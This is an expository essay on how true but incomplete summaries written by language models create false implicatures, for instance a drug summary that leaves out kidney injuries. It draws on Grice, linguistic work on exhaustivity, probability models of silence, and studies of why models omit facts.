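# False implicature from omission in machine-generated summaries

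## What a summary says and what it implies

A summary can mislead readers even when every sentence in it is true. Readers tend to assume that a summary includes the important parts of the original, so they conclude that anything missing did not happen or hardly mattered. Philosophers of language have studied such inferences since the 1960s. They use the term conversational implicature for something that an utterance conveys without stating it, and that the audience works out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. An implicature is false when the unstated message is untrue, even though everything stated is true. False implicatures matter more in practice now that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write summaries that people act on. Lin, Welch and colleagues describe in *OmitEHR* (2026) how hospitals increasingly use these models to condense patients'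 records.

In an invented example, a trial of a blood-pressure drug in 400 adults reports a fall of 9 points, headaches in 12% of patients and three hospital admissions for kidney injury. A program summarizes the report in two sentences: "The drug lowered blood pressure by 9 points. Some patients had headaches."

Both sentences are true. Blood pressure fell by 9 points, and 12% of 400 is 48 people, which counts as "some". But someone who reads only the summary will come away with the false belief that nobody in the trial suffered anything worse than a headache, though neither sentence states this. A patient deciding whether to take the drug would want to know about the three admissions even if the trial report doesn't claim that the drug caused them. The second sentence causes most of the problem, because mentioning headaches makes it look as if the summary has covered the side effects. If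 the summary had stopped after the blood-pressure result, a careful reader might have wondered about side effects.

### Saying and implicating

The standard vocabulary comes from the British philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker "implicates", a verb he introduced to cover implying, suggesting and hinting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an example in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." She has said only that she has to work, but she has implicated that she is not going. If Alan had asked what she was doing that day, the same words would have conveyed a different message.

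To implicate something is to express a belief in a certain way, while to infer something is to acquire a belief, though everyday English blurs the two. In Barb and Alan's exchange, the implicature and the inference match, so the difference is hard to see. The reader of a machine-written summary plainly makes an inference, but it is much less clear what, if anything, corresponds to it on the machine's side.

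Grice also saw that the two layers can differ in truth, as they do in the drug summary: "what is said may be true—what is implicated may be false". He had already allowed in 1961, in a passage that Bianchi quotes in *Implicating*, that a remark could be true and still very misleading.

Some implicatures, which Grice called conventional, depend on a particular word. In "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave", the word "therefore" suggests that bravery follows from being English. No word in the drug summary works this way, so what it implies about side effects must come from what readers expect of people who give them information.

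### The cooperative principle and the maxims

Grice's account of those expectations starts from the idea that talk is a joint activity with a shared purpose. Under his cooperative principle, each speaker should contribute what that purpose requires at that stage of the exchange. He grouped the more specific maxims under four headings. Speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (Quality). They should be relevant (Relation) and clear, which includes being brief and orderly (Manner). The fourth heading, Quantity, has two halves. Speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and they should not be more informative than that. In Grice's comparison, someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

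Grice had doubts about the "no more" half. He thought that too much information might merely waste time, or that the maxim of relation might already rule it out. His doubts are hard to share in the case of summaries, since a summary that kept everything would be useless. Whether a particular omission is a fault depends on the summary's purpose. The two sentences may be enough for a statistician pooling blood-pressure readings from forty trials, but they give a patient less information than the first half of the maxim requires.

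A summarizer often cannot know which of these people will read the summary. Grice discussed a similar problem when explaining why "I found a tortoise in a house" suggests that the house was not the speaker's own. He compared information to money because the giver often does not know how the recipient will use it. If a detail would let the hearer answer a wide range of further questions, there is a presumption that the speaker should include it. The kidney admissions look like such a detail, since they bear on whether to take the drug at all, who should avoid it and what a doctor should monitor.

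Grice wrote his maxims for "talk exchanges", and a summary may not be one. He considered treating the maxims as a kind of contract between speakers but gave up the idea, partly because it fitted letter writing badly. He hoped instead to show that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information has reason to follow the maxims, though he admitted he was not sure he could. If he was right, the same reason applies to written summaries, whose readers want only information.

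Grice described four ways speakers can fail to fulfil a maxim. They can opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"). They can face a clash between maxims, as when a friend who does not know the name of a town can only answer "Somewhere in the South of France". They can flout a maxim so blatantly that the hearer looks for an implied meaning. They can also violate one quietly, and Grice noted that they are then liable to mislead.

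### The reference letter and the garage

Grice's most famous example involves flouting, or openly breaking, a conversational maxim. A teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and says only that the student's command of English is excellent and his attendance at tutorials has been regular. The reader reasons roughly as follows. The teacher has not opted out, since he wrote the letter. He must know how good the student is, since he taught him. He also knows that the reader wants more information than this. So he must want to convey something he is reluctant to write down, and that makes sense only if he thinks the student is no good at philosophy.

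In both the drug summary and this letter, the reader infers something from what is left out. The hiring committee notices the omission because everyone knows that a reference for a philosophy job should discuss philosophy, so it takes the silence as bad news, as the teacher intended. The patient, however, doesn't have the trial report, and two sentences about benefit and side effects look complete. She doesn't notice that anything is missing and wrongly takes the silence as good news.

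Another of Grice's examples is closer to the drug summary. A driver is standing beside a car that has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver infers that the garage is, or at least may be, open, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. His inference depends on assuming that the passer-by is following the conversational maxims, and nothing suggests otherwise. If the passer-by knew the garage was shut, the remark would be true but would still send the driver on a wasted walk. The reader of the drug summary likewise relies on a maxim without being able to see that it has been broken.

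### Where the definition assumes a mind

Grice's definition covers both examples. A speaker who, by saying one thing (call it *p*), has implicated another (call it *q*) has done so conversationally if three conditions hold:

1. The hearer may presume that the speaker is observing the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle.
2. To keep that presumption, the hearer has to suppose that the speaker believes *q*.
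3. The speaker believes that the hearer is able to see why this supposition is necessary, and expects the hearer to credit the speaker with that belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these conditions cooperative presumption, determinacy and mutual knowledge. In the drug case, *p* is the pair of sentences and *q* is "there was no worse side effect". If a doctor had written the summary, the reader would presume that she meant to be helpful, would have to suppose that she knew of nothing worse, and would assume that she expected readers to realize this.

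Each condition refers to the speaker's mind. Cooperative presumption involves a purpose and determinacy involves a belief, but both concern what a hearer may or must suppose about the speaker, and people can suppose such things about a program, rightly or wrongly. Mutual knowledge is stricter because it requires the speaker to actually think something about the hearer.

The preamble also assumes that there is already an implicature for the definition to classify. To implicate is to mean something, which in Grice's theory requires a communicative intention: the intention to get an audience to believe something partly by their recognizing that very intention. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* calls the intention reflexive because the hearer's recognition of it is part of its content. Allott's *Conversational Implicature* gives the example of an employee who speaks in a croaky voice, hoping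 that his boss will infer that he is ill and send him home. The employee intends the inference but does not intend the boss to recognize that intention, so he has implicated nothing. A speaker also does not implicate where she grew up merely because her accent reveals it.

The last steps of Grice's procedure for working out an implicature are a little less strict. They require that the speaker intends the hearer to think *q*, or is "at least willing to allow" it. A doctor who never considered how readers would take the missing kidney cases, but wouldn't mind the inference, would meet this condition. The condition still depends on the speaker's state of mind. Some philosophers reduce that dependence further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, Saul and Green define implicature normatively, roughly by what a hearer would be right to suppose.

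Another difficulty is that Grice writes of implicating by saying something, and an omission is a case of not saying. Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, argues that not saying a thing can generate an implicature, especially when people expected to hear it, and he finds it unclear what Grice would have thought. *Saying (nothing) and conversational implicatures* (2023) likewise defends an account on which a person can mean something by saying nothing at all. The drug example does not depend on settling this, because the summary contains two sentences and the message arises from someone offering those two and no others as the summary.

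Two features help to identify a conversational implicature. First, it must be calculable, meaning that it can be derived from the words, the maxims and the context, even if the hearer grasps it immediately. Second, it can be cancelled. Barb could have added, "But I might be able to leave early," and Alan would no longer conclude that she was staying away. The summary could have ended, "Serious adverse events are not covered here." The sentence about headaches would still be true, but it would no longer be reassuring. Context can also cancel an implicature, for instance if the two sentences appeared under the heading "Common side effects".

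### Lying, misleading and leaving out

If Barb did not have to work, she lied to Alan. If she did have to work but was going to the party anyway, she misled him without lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cautions that no definition of lying is universally accepted, but the dictionary definition, a false statement made with the intention to deceive, is enough to separate the two cases. Jennifer Saul's stock example is President Clinton's remark about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship," according to a review of her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The remark may have been true if taken strictly in the present tense, but listeners took it to mean that there had never been an improper relationship.

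Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, finds no good conceptual, empirical or moral reason to distinguish lying from misleading. He holds that getting people to believe falsehoods by telling them truths is morally no better than lying to them. He has a point about the consequences, since a patient misled by the drug summary is no better informed than one who was lied to. The distinction still matters for anyone checking summaries, because a test that looks only for false sentences will pass the drug summary. Calling a summary misleading also doesn't settle whether anyone misled the reader. A road sign turned by the wind is misleading, though nobody misled the drivers who follow it. Deliberately misleading people with true statements is called paltering, a term that *JANUS* (2026), a study of distortion in factually grounded text from language models, takes from research on human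 communication.

People who evaluate machine-written summaries also distinguish hallucinations from omissions. A hallucination is a statement that the source does not support. An omission is something important in the source that the summary leaves out. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* records one hallucination that described a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve as "severe". A checker can find an error like that by comparing the word with the chart. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that omissions leave no text in the summary to inspect.

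Identifying omissions also requires a judgment that identifying hallucinations does not. Lin and colleagues split it into two parts: whether a piece of the source belongs in the summary, and whether its content appears there. The first part is close to Grice's "as informative as is required", applied to hospital notes. In the chart-review evaluation, ten physicians gave free-text comments on 147 summaries, in which Lin and colleagues counted 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. The physicians volunteered these comments and did not audit the summaries line by line, so the figures reflect what they happened to notice. The omission count is probably too low, since a doctor can miss a gap for the same reason that the patient does.

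An omission is different from a false implicature. A cardiologist who has already read the trial report will not be fooled by the two-sentence summary, even though it omits the kidney cases. The omission is a relation between two texts, whereas a false implicature needs an audience and, on Grice's theory, a speaker. Bianchi describes Grice's view as holding that speakers, not sentences, implicate. If a doctor had written the summary, we could ask what she knew and what she wanted her readers to think. But a program wrote it, and whether such programs have communicative intentions is disputed. If they don't, it is unclear whether they can implicate anything and, if they can't, what determines the message that readers receive.

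## How a reader gets from "not mentioned" to "not there"

Readers cannot see inside the program that wrote a summary, but they reason about what it wrote. Their reasoning relies on Grice's maxim of quantity, the rule that speakers should give enough information. Linguists have studied this reasoning most closely in a much smaller case, the word "some".

### From "some" to "not all"

When somebody says "Some athletes smoke", hearers usually conclude that not all athletes do. The word "some" doesn't mean this by itself, since the speaker could go on to say "indeed, all of them do" without contradicting herself. The hearer gets there in four steps:

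1. The speaker could have said "All athletes smoke", which is more informative and just as short.
2. She did not say it.
3. Cooperative speakers give the relevant information they have, so she was not in a position to say it.
4. She knows whether all athletes smoke, so she must have held back because it is false.

Step 1 requires the hearer to have in mind some alternatives, or more informative things the speaker could have said instead. Step 4 depends on the hearer assuming that the speaker knew whether the unmentioned thing was true, which is called the competence assumption.

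Without the competence assumption, the argument stops at step 3. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and she answers, "Some athletes smoke." Fred will normally conclude that she doesn't know about the rest. Grice likewise took "Somewhere in the South of France" as a sign that the speaker doesn't know which town.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested how much the speaker's knowledge matters, using a version of Grice's reference letter. They showed 95 undergraduates an invented application to study mathematics from a pupil called James, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. The undergraduates then read that James was punctual and did his best to look smart. Ratings fell when this came from the teacher who had taught him maths throughout his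 A-level course, but did not change reliably when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. If the maths teacher had already praised James's mathematics, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings. The contrast between teacher and tutor was modest and significant only on a one-sided test, but it fits the four steps, which predict that silence about James's mathematics counts against him when it comes from someone who would know how good he is at it.

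Linguists call the strengthened reading of a sentence its exhaustive interpretation. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, give the question "Among Gloria, Adam, Fred and Sue, who attended the show today?" A hearer who gets the answer "Adam did" tends to infer that the other three stayed away. The general formula takes what the speaker said and adds the negation of every relevant alternative:

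exhaustive reading of S = S, and not A₁, and not A₂, and so on,

where A₁, A₂ and the rest are the relevant alternatives that do not already follow from S. For "Some athletes smoke", the alternative is "All athletes smoke", so the formula gives "Some athletes smoke, and not all athletes smoke". For "Adam did", the alternatives are that Gloria did, that Fred did and that Sue did.

### What a length limit does to the inference

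A summary answers a question too, roughly "What matters in this document?" A patient who reads the drug summary exhaustively concludes that the fall in blood pressure and the headaches matter and that nothing else in the trial report does.

The competence assumption looks safer here than in ordinary talk. Gina may never have looked into the smoking habits of athletes, but the summarizer had the whole trial report in front of it, including the page with the three kidney admissions. The patient therefore has no obvious reason to put the silence down to ignorance. (A program can fail to use a passage that it has received, but many readers won't think of that.)

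A summary's length limit weakens the inference from silence to absence. Harris and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to reading a railway timetable. A timetable lists every stop, so if the one for the Cardiff to London train omits Oxford, the train doesn't stop there. They call such a source epistemically closed, and say that closure comes in degrees. Someone who has looked all over the house for a red sock can be certain that it is lost, while someone who has looked only in the drawer and the washing machine can be fairly certain. A summary is never as closed as a timetable. The patient knows that two sentences have replaced a long report, so she can't conclude that something is absent just because it is unmentioned. By that reasoning, the trial would also have had no start date and no doctors, since the summary mentions neither.

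What survives is a threshold. If a summarizer fills the available space in order of importance, it leaves a fact out only when everything it has included matters at least as much. Writing imp(x) for how much a fact matters to the reader, we get:

imp(anything omitted) ≤ imp(the least important thing included)

Implied completeness is the message that nothing left out of the summary matters more than what was included. The patient can still conclude from this that the report contained no kidney injuries, but she needs the extra premise that kidney injuries matter more than the least important thing in the summary. If they do, the summary would have mentioned any that the report contained.

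The threshold explains why the sentence about headaches misleads readers. Without that sentence, the least important item in the drug summary would be the trial's main result, and many serious matters, including kidney injuries, could rank below it. Once the summary mentions headaches, the threshold drops to a headache, and almost anyone would rank a hospital admission above that. If the second sentence had reported a death instead, it would have had much less of this effect, because a kidney injury could easily rank below a death.

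Peot and Shachter (1998), in *Learning From What You Don't Observe*, built the same asymmetry into a model for computer programs that diagnose illness. Their model assumes that a patient who hears "What is bothering you today?" mentions severe symptoms more readily than mild ones. In their example, a heart attack and a condition that causes a rash each start with a probability of 1%. If the patient complains of a rash and doesn't mention chest pain, the probability of a heart attack falls to 0.18%. If the patient complains of chest pain and doesn't mention a rash, the probability of a rash falls only to 0.4%.

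Part of the first drop comes from the rash complaint itself. We can work out how much by assuming that patients are ten times as likely to mention a symptom they have as to comment on one they lack, which reproduces both figures. Under that assumption, silence about chest pain would by itself lower the probability of a heart attack to about 0.36%. The rash complaint then halves that probability, because it suggests that this patient mentions minor problems. The mention of headaches has the same effect on a reader of the drug summary.

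The threshold reading assumes that summarizers drop the least important things first. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for such an order in 13 language models. The researchers had the models summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and tracked which questions a reader could still answer at each length. For 200 abstracts of clinical trials, the study's focus and the condition treated appeared even in ten-word summaries, while the study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Adverse effects appeared steadily in the summaries even though only 26% of the abstracts covered them, so the models were not dropping topics just because they were rare.

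The models do seem to rank information by importance, but their ranking matched the judgments of human experts only weakly. That comparison is rough, because only three experts rated the questions for clinical trials, and they rated general questions instead of particular facts. If the finding holds up, though, a program's summaries can follow a consistent order of importance and still mislead the patient, because she assumes that the order matches her own.

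### Too many implicatures

The four-step argument also yields implicatures that nobody draws, a problem philosophers call overgeneration. "Several athletes smoke", "Some athletes smoke regularly" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are all more informative than "Some athletes smoke". The speaker said none of them, so by the same four steps hearers should infer that all three are false, but they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument is unreliable as it stands, and that it seems convincing for "not all" only because we already know that people infer it.

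The drug summary has the same problem. "12% of patients had headaches" is more informative than "Some patients had headaches", but no reader of the second sentence concludes that the figure wasn't 12%. The threshold explains this case well enough. A reader who knows that space is short doesn't expect the exact percentage, so she infers nothing from its absence.

But the threshold does not help with the symmetry problem, which is the hardest form of overgeneration. Suppose a speaker knows whether A and B are true and says only A. She could have said "A and B" or "A and not B", and either would have been more informative. If we can infer that the first is false because she didn't say it, we should be able to infer the same about the second, but if A is true, one of them must be true.

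In the drug case, the summary could have included "Three patients had kidney injuries" or "No patients had kidney injuries", but it includes neither. The patient takes the absence of the first sentence as evidence that it is false. The same reasoning applied to the second sentence would lead her to conclude that someone's kidneys were injured.

One tradition in linguistics stipulates that "A and B" counts as an alternative and "A and not B" does not. This gives the right results but doesn't explain why readers treat the two so differently. Another approach explains the difference by effort, since "A and not B" takes longer to say. Swanson's counterexample is "Prayer is permitted here", which usually suggests that prayer is not required. The speaker could have said "required" or "optional", which are equally short, but hearers take her to be ruling out only "required". Effort also fails to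 explain the drug summary, where the two missing sentences are the same length.

What readers already expect may do better. Cremers and colleagues examine a family of mathematical models known as the Rational Speech Act framework. The models start from an imaginary literal listener, who believes what the words say and reads nothing into them. A speaker then chooses among messages by weighing how well each would inform that listener against how much effort it takes:

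usefulness of message u in situation w = log L₀(w | u) − cost(u)

Here L₀(w | u) is the probability that the literal listener assigns to the true situation w after hearing u. The more useful a message is, the more likely the speaker is to choose it. A more sophisticated listener then infers from the message the situation that probably led to it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this breaks the symmetry. Readers expect kidney injuries in 20% of trials like this one. The short summary takes 0 units of effort, adding either sentence about kidneys takes 1, and the writer's chance of choosing a message is proportional to e raised to the power of its usefulness. A writer who knows of kidney injuries will then leave them out about 35% of the time, because the short summary would leave the literal listener far from the truth. A writer who knows there were none will stay silent about 69%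 of the time, because the listener already thinks so. A reader who sees no mention of kidneys therefore lowers her estimate from 20% to about 11%. The difference doesn't come from effort, which is the same for both sentences, but from the writer having more reason to report surprising news than to confirm what readers already believe.

The same model makes an odd prediction when readers expect bad news. If they think that kidney injuries occur in 90% of such trials, silence should raise their estimate to about 97%, since a writer needn't report what everyone assumes. Cremers and colleagues tested for this effect in people and did not find it, although what people chose to say did depend on what was likely beforehand. The models that best fitted their data treated the exhaustive reading as part of the sentence's meaning, as if it contained an unspoken "only". If that is correct, readers may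 read a sentence exhaustively without first working out what its writer was thinking, which would make it easier to read a program's sentences that way too. But the experiment used simple messages, so its findings may not apply to summaries of trial reports.

### Lacking a sufficient reason

On Swanson's account, an omission implies that the speaker lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say the missing thing. He calls this an omissive implicature. It avoids the contradiction because it is weaker than implying that the missing thing is false. A speaker can lack sufficient reason to say that prayer is required and also lack sufficient reason to say that it is optional.

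The hearer then asks why the speaker didn't say more. She may not know more. If he thinks she does, one of the two unsaid sentences must be false, and he has to decide which. Swanson thinks that quite small considerations can settle this. Being told that prayer is not required makes clear what a visitor may do, which is more useful than being told that it is "not optional" and having to work out whether it is required or forbidden. A prayer requirement would also be more surprising, so a speaker who knew of one would do better to state it outright.

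In other settings the choice goes the other way. A nurse who tells a patient in a waiting room "You can come in now" normally means that the patient has to come in, because a direct order might sound rude. Swanson also discusses an interviewer who asked a U.S. Steel spokesman whether convict labourers were buried at a certain site. The spokesman answered "Possibly, quite possibly" but said he couldn't confirm it. Swanson thinks he conveyed that convicts were buried there while avoiding an admission that could have made his employer liable. Swanson doubts that any rule without exceptions covers all these cases. Readers of summaries also interpret omissions differently depending on the setting. A patient may find silence about side effects reassuring in a summary from her hospital but suspicious in one from the drug's manufacturer.

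Swanson's formula, applied to the drug summary, gives "The program didn't have sufficient reason to mention the kidney injuries." Whether this makes sense depends on what we mean by a reason. If a reason is a consideration weighed before acting, the sentence presupposes that the program weighs considerations, which is open to dispute. If a reason is whatever caused the program to leave the injuries out, then every omission has a reason, and the patient learns nothing about her drug.

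But we also use "reason" for a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone has thought about it. A gas leak is a reason to leave the house even if nobody has smelled it. In this sense, the sentence means that nothing in the trial report made kidney injuries worth mentioning to this reader. That claim makes sense for a program's summary, though it is false, and it is all the patient needs for her inference. People similarly take a silent smoke alarm to show that there is no reason to leave, without supposing that the alarm has considered the question, and nobody would say that the alarm implicates anything. So Swanson's formula can explain why the patient's inference is intelligible without showing that she is responding to an implicature.

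Grice's account also suggests where the inference goes wrong. He held that when several explanations would make sense of what a speaker did, the implicature is that one of them is true. In the drug case, the patient thinks of two explanations, that there were no serious side effects or that any there were hardly mattered, and both are false. If she also considered that the program might have left out something important, her list would include a true explanation, and she would no longer have grounds for feeling reassured.

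Swanson makes a similar point about coercion. Someone's silence doesn't imply consent if threats have kept them from speaking, because the threats are enough to explain the silence. He argues that hearers have to take such explanations seriously before they read anything more into silence. A reader who knows that programs miss things also has another explanation for an omission, and how much weight she should give it depends on how often they miss things.

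### Putting a number on silence

We can use probability theory to calculate how much a reader should infer from an omission. Let f be a fact that the source may contain, such as a serious side effect. Let P(f) be the reader's probability for f before she reads the summary, and let m be the chance that the summary mentions f if f is true. Assume for now that the summary never comments on f if f is false.

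Silence can then come about in two ways. Either f is true and the summary left it out, which has probability P(f)(1 − m), or f is false, which has probability 1 − P(f). The probability of f given silence is the first of these divided by their sum:

P(f | silence) = P(f)(1 − m) / [P(f)(1 − m) + 1 − P(f)]

Suppose the patient starts with P(f) = 0.2 and assumes that a summary would mention a serious side effect 95% of the time. The formula gives 0.01 / 0.81, or about 1.2%. If the program actually mentions serious side effects only 60% of the time, the correct figure is 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9.1%. Among 1,000 summaries that mention no serious side effect, about 91 would have omitted one, compared with the 12 or so she would expect.

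The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. Silence multiplies the odds of f by 1 − m. The patient's odds start at 1 to 4, and they fall to 1 to 80 if m is 95%, but only to 1 to 10 if m is 60%. Small differences in m matter a great deal when m is close to 1. A reader who assumes 99% when the truth is 95% ends up with odds one-fifth of what they should be.

Peot and Shachter use a slightly more general version. They call m the "reportability" of a symptom, and they allow for people who mention that they don't have a symptom. The ratio of the chance that someone mentions a symptom when it is present to the chance that they mention it when it is absent is what they call the reporting bias, B. Silence then multiplies the odds by

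B(1 − m) / (B − m)

which gets closer to 1 − m as B grows. In their example of a rash, m is 0.95 and B is 5, so the multiplier is about 0.06, and a starting probability of 20% would fall to about 1.5% instead of 1.2%. They tried the method on a program for diagnosing compressed nerves in the hand and arm, by entering three symptoms of a particular nerve disorder at the elbow. With no reporting bias, carpal tunnel syndrome, which is far more common at that clinic, remained almost as probable as the elbow disorder. As they raised the bias, the probabilities of the competing disorders fell by more than a factor of ten, because the patient hadn't mentioned the symptoms that those disorders would cause.

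Explicit denials matter in medicine, where "There were no serious adverse events" is an ordinary sentence. Suppose the patient thinks a summary would include that sentence half the time when it is true. Silence is then less reassuring, because the all-clear is missing too. With m still at 0.95, her probability of a serious side effect is about 2.4%, twice the earlier figure. If summaries gave the all-clear as reliably as they gave the warning, silence would not change her estimate. Harris and colleagues state the general condition for their reference letters: silence counts against a claim only if it is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

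Readers rarely know m, so they have to estimate it from the summary. Peot and Shachter model a similar inference about patients. In their model, the more symptoms a patient reports, the more forthcoming he is assumed to be, and the more strongly his not mentioning a symptom suggests that he doesn't have it. If readers reason in the same way, a detailed summary will make them more confident that it has left nothing important out. That would be reasonable if more detailed summaries also covered more of the important facts. But a program might give four details about headaches and still leave out the kidneys. The extra detail would then raise the reader's estimate of m without raising m.

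Asking for a second summary helps less than one might expect. If m is 0.6 and two summaries are independent, two omissions should lower the patient's estimate from 20% to about 3.8%. But *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* found that a model's repeated summaries of a trial abstract largely contained the same claims, with an agreement score of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the second summary is certain to have the same gaps as the first, it adds no information and her estimate should stay at 9.1%. For most models, the right estimate is presumably between these two figures.

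### When the reader infers proportions

A summary of many documents also invites readers to infer that it keeps roughly the proportions of its source. This unstated message is called implied representativeness. Suppose 80 of 200 customer reviews of a pair of headphones report that the battery failed, and a program condenses the reviews into five points, which cover sound, comfort, price, delivery and colour. A shopper who reads the five points will probably conclude that the battery is fine, or at least that few people have had trouble with it.

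Her conclusion would be reasonable if each of the summary's five points came from a review picked at random. Since 40% of the reviews report battery failure, each pick would have a 60% chance of missing the complaint, and the chance that all five missed it would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If only 5% of the reviews reported it, that chance would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The omission is therefore about ten times more likely at the 5% rate than at the 40% rate. A shopper who initially thought the two rates equally likely should end up about 91% confident in the 5% rate, even though the true rate is 40%.

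Programs don't pick reviews at random, and the strength of the shopper's inference depends on how she thinks the program chooses what to include. If she thinks it lists the most common topics, she should be even more confident, since a complaint in 80 of 200 reviews would almost certainly make a list of five. But if she knows that the shop instructed the program to list what buyers liked, she can't infer anything about the battery from the omission.

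A summary can also get the proportions wrong without omitting anything. "Some buyers had battery problems" is true if 80 out of 200 did, but the shopper may infer "not many" from "some", just as hearers infer "not all". A summary can also make a rare complaint seem more common than it is. If two buyers out of 200 complained about a scratched case and the program includes this as one of its five points, the complaint gets as much space as the sound quality.

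Completeness and representativeness can also require different summaries of the same source. Three of the 400 patients in the drug trial (less than 1%) went to hospital with kidney injuries. A summary that described five randomly chosen patients would miss all three about 96% of the time, so it could be representative and still leave out what the patient most needs to know. A summary that put the most serious events first would include the kidney injuries, but might leave her thinking they were common unless it also gave the number.

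## How summarizing systems come to leave things out, and how often

The size of the patient's error depends on m, the chance that a summary mentions an important fact when its source contains one. Nobody seems to have measured m directly, but researchers have counted omissions in thousands of machine-written summaries. Those counts are easier to interpret if we know why facts go missing, which depends partly on how a language model writes.

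### One token at a time

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token, given the source, the user's request and the summary so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a special token that ends the summary. The program never has to list facts and cross some out. The kidney admissions are missing from the drug summary because the software picked other tokens wherever a sentence about them could have started.

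Whether a summary leaves something out depends partly on chance. Suppose that after the sentence about headaches, a summary has a 60% chance of ending and a 40% chance of going on to mention the kidney injuries. (Real models choose among thousands of tokens, but two options are enough to show the effect.) Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add to 1. At a temperature of 1, the kidney injuries appear in 40% of summaries. At 0.5, they appear in 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or about 31%. At 0, the system always takes the most likely option, so they never appear. A lower temperature makes summaries more consistent, but it can also cause every summary to omit the same fact.

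The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, including news reports, abstracts and other summaries that people wrote. They usually then train it on sample answers, and after that on human raters' comparisons of answers, which makes the kind of answer raters prefer more likely. A model's omissions therefore depend partly on what the sample summaries left out and on what the raters liked. Raters are probably better at catching awkward sentences than omissions, since someone who hasn't read the trial report can't tell that the kidney injuries are missing.

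The requested length also matters. The comparison of 13 models suggested that it determines how far down the model's order of importance a summary goes.

### Dropped, unused or excluded

A summary can omit a fact from the source because other material took up the space, because the fact never influenced the output, or because an instruction excluded it.

The threshold reasoning depends on crowding out, in which the passage about kidney injuries makes a sentence about them more likely, but not likely enough to get into a two-sentence summary. The model "weighed" the passage only in the sense that the passage affected the probabilities. One test is to ask for a longer summary. If the kidney injuries appear at 100 words, the model was able to use the passage, and the length limit probably kept them out of the shorter summary.

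Some material is left out because it never reaches the model. The tool in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4, could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. Physicians mentioned such technical limits 27 times in their comments, and one complained that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes. Newer models accept far more text, but they can use only what they are given. Doctors at a Stanford hospital tried a tool that ran on Google's later Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), it missed laboratory results stored outside the clinical notes and events that happened after it had produced its overnight draft. Programs that find their own sources can also leave them unopened. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026),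 in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the web pages it cited.

A passage can also reach the model but barely affect its output. Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that language models performed best when relevant information was at the beginning or end of a long input, and much worse when it was in the middle. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes one explanation, which is that attention gives extra weight to the two ends regardless of what they contain. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next token.

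In summaries, position seems to matter less. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of news and Amazon reviews with different parts of their sources. Average similarity was only slightly higher for the beginning (0.83 to 0.86) than for the middle and the end (0.82 to 0.84). *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political news, found almost no difference between putting the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first. Position may explain some omissions, but a reader can't assume that the missing facts were in the middle of the source.

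A model may leave material out because of its instructions. This is obvious with the shop that asks for a list of what buyers liked, but it can also happen unintentionally. The chart-review tool used one fixed prompt, or set of instructions, for both emergency and primary care physicians, although they look for different things in a patient's history. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that this probably caused some of the omissions.

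All three causes can produce the same two sentences about the drug, but they undermine the patient's reasoning at different points. If the program dropped the kidney injuries to make room for the headaches, she was right that the summary followed an order of importance but wrong about the order. If the page about the kidney injuries never reached the model, her competence assumption was false. If the hospital had told the program to cover only common side effects, she misunderstood what the summary was about.

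Even someone who has the source may be unable to tell whether other material displaced a missing passage or the passage had no effect on the summary at all. For example, one physician complained that a chart summary didn't mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarized notes did.

### Conversations and novels

Omissions were common before chatbots became popular. In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) had six older models summarize chats, emails, meetings and customer-service exchanges, and compared the results with human-written summaries. At least 70% of each model's summaries lacked something the human version included, and for meetings and customer service the figure was close to 90%. The measure was strict, since a single missing word could count. The missing material came from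 every part of the conversations.

Omitting a single detail can make a true summary misleading. In one example, Adam and Karen are worried that May is depressed, and Karen decides to ask a friend who is a psychologist. A model's summary ends, "Karen will call her friend for advice." This is true, but because it omits the friend's profession, a reader will probably conclude that nobody is consulting a professional.

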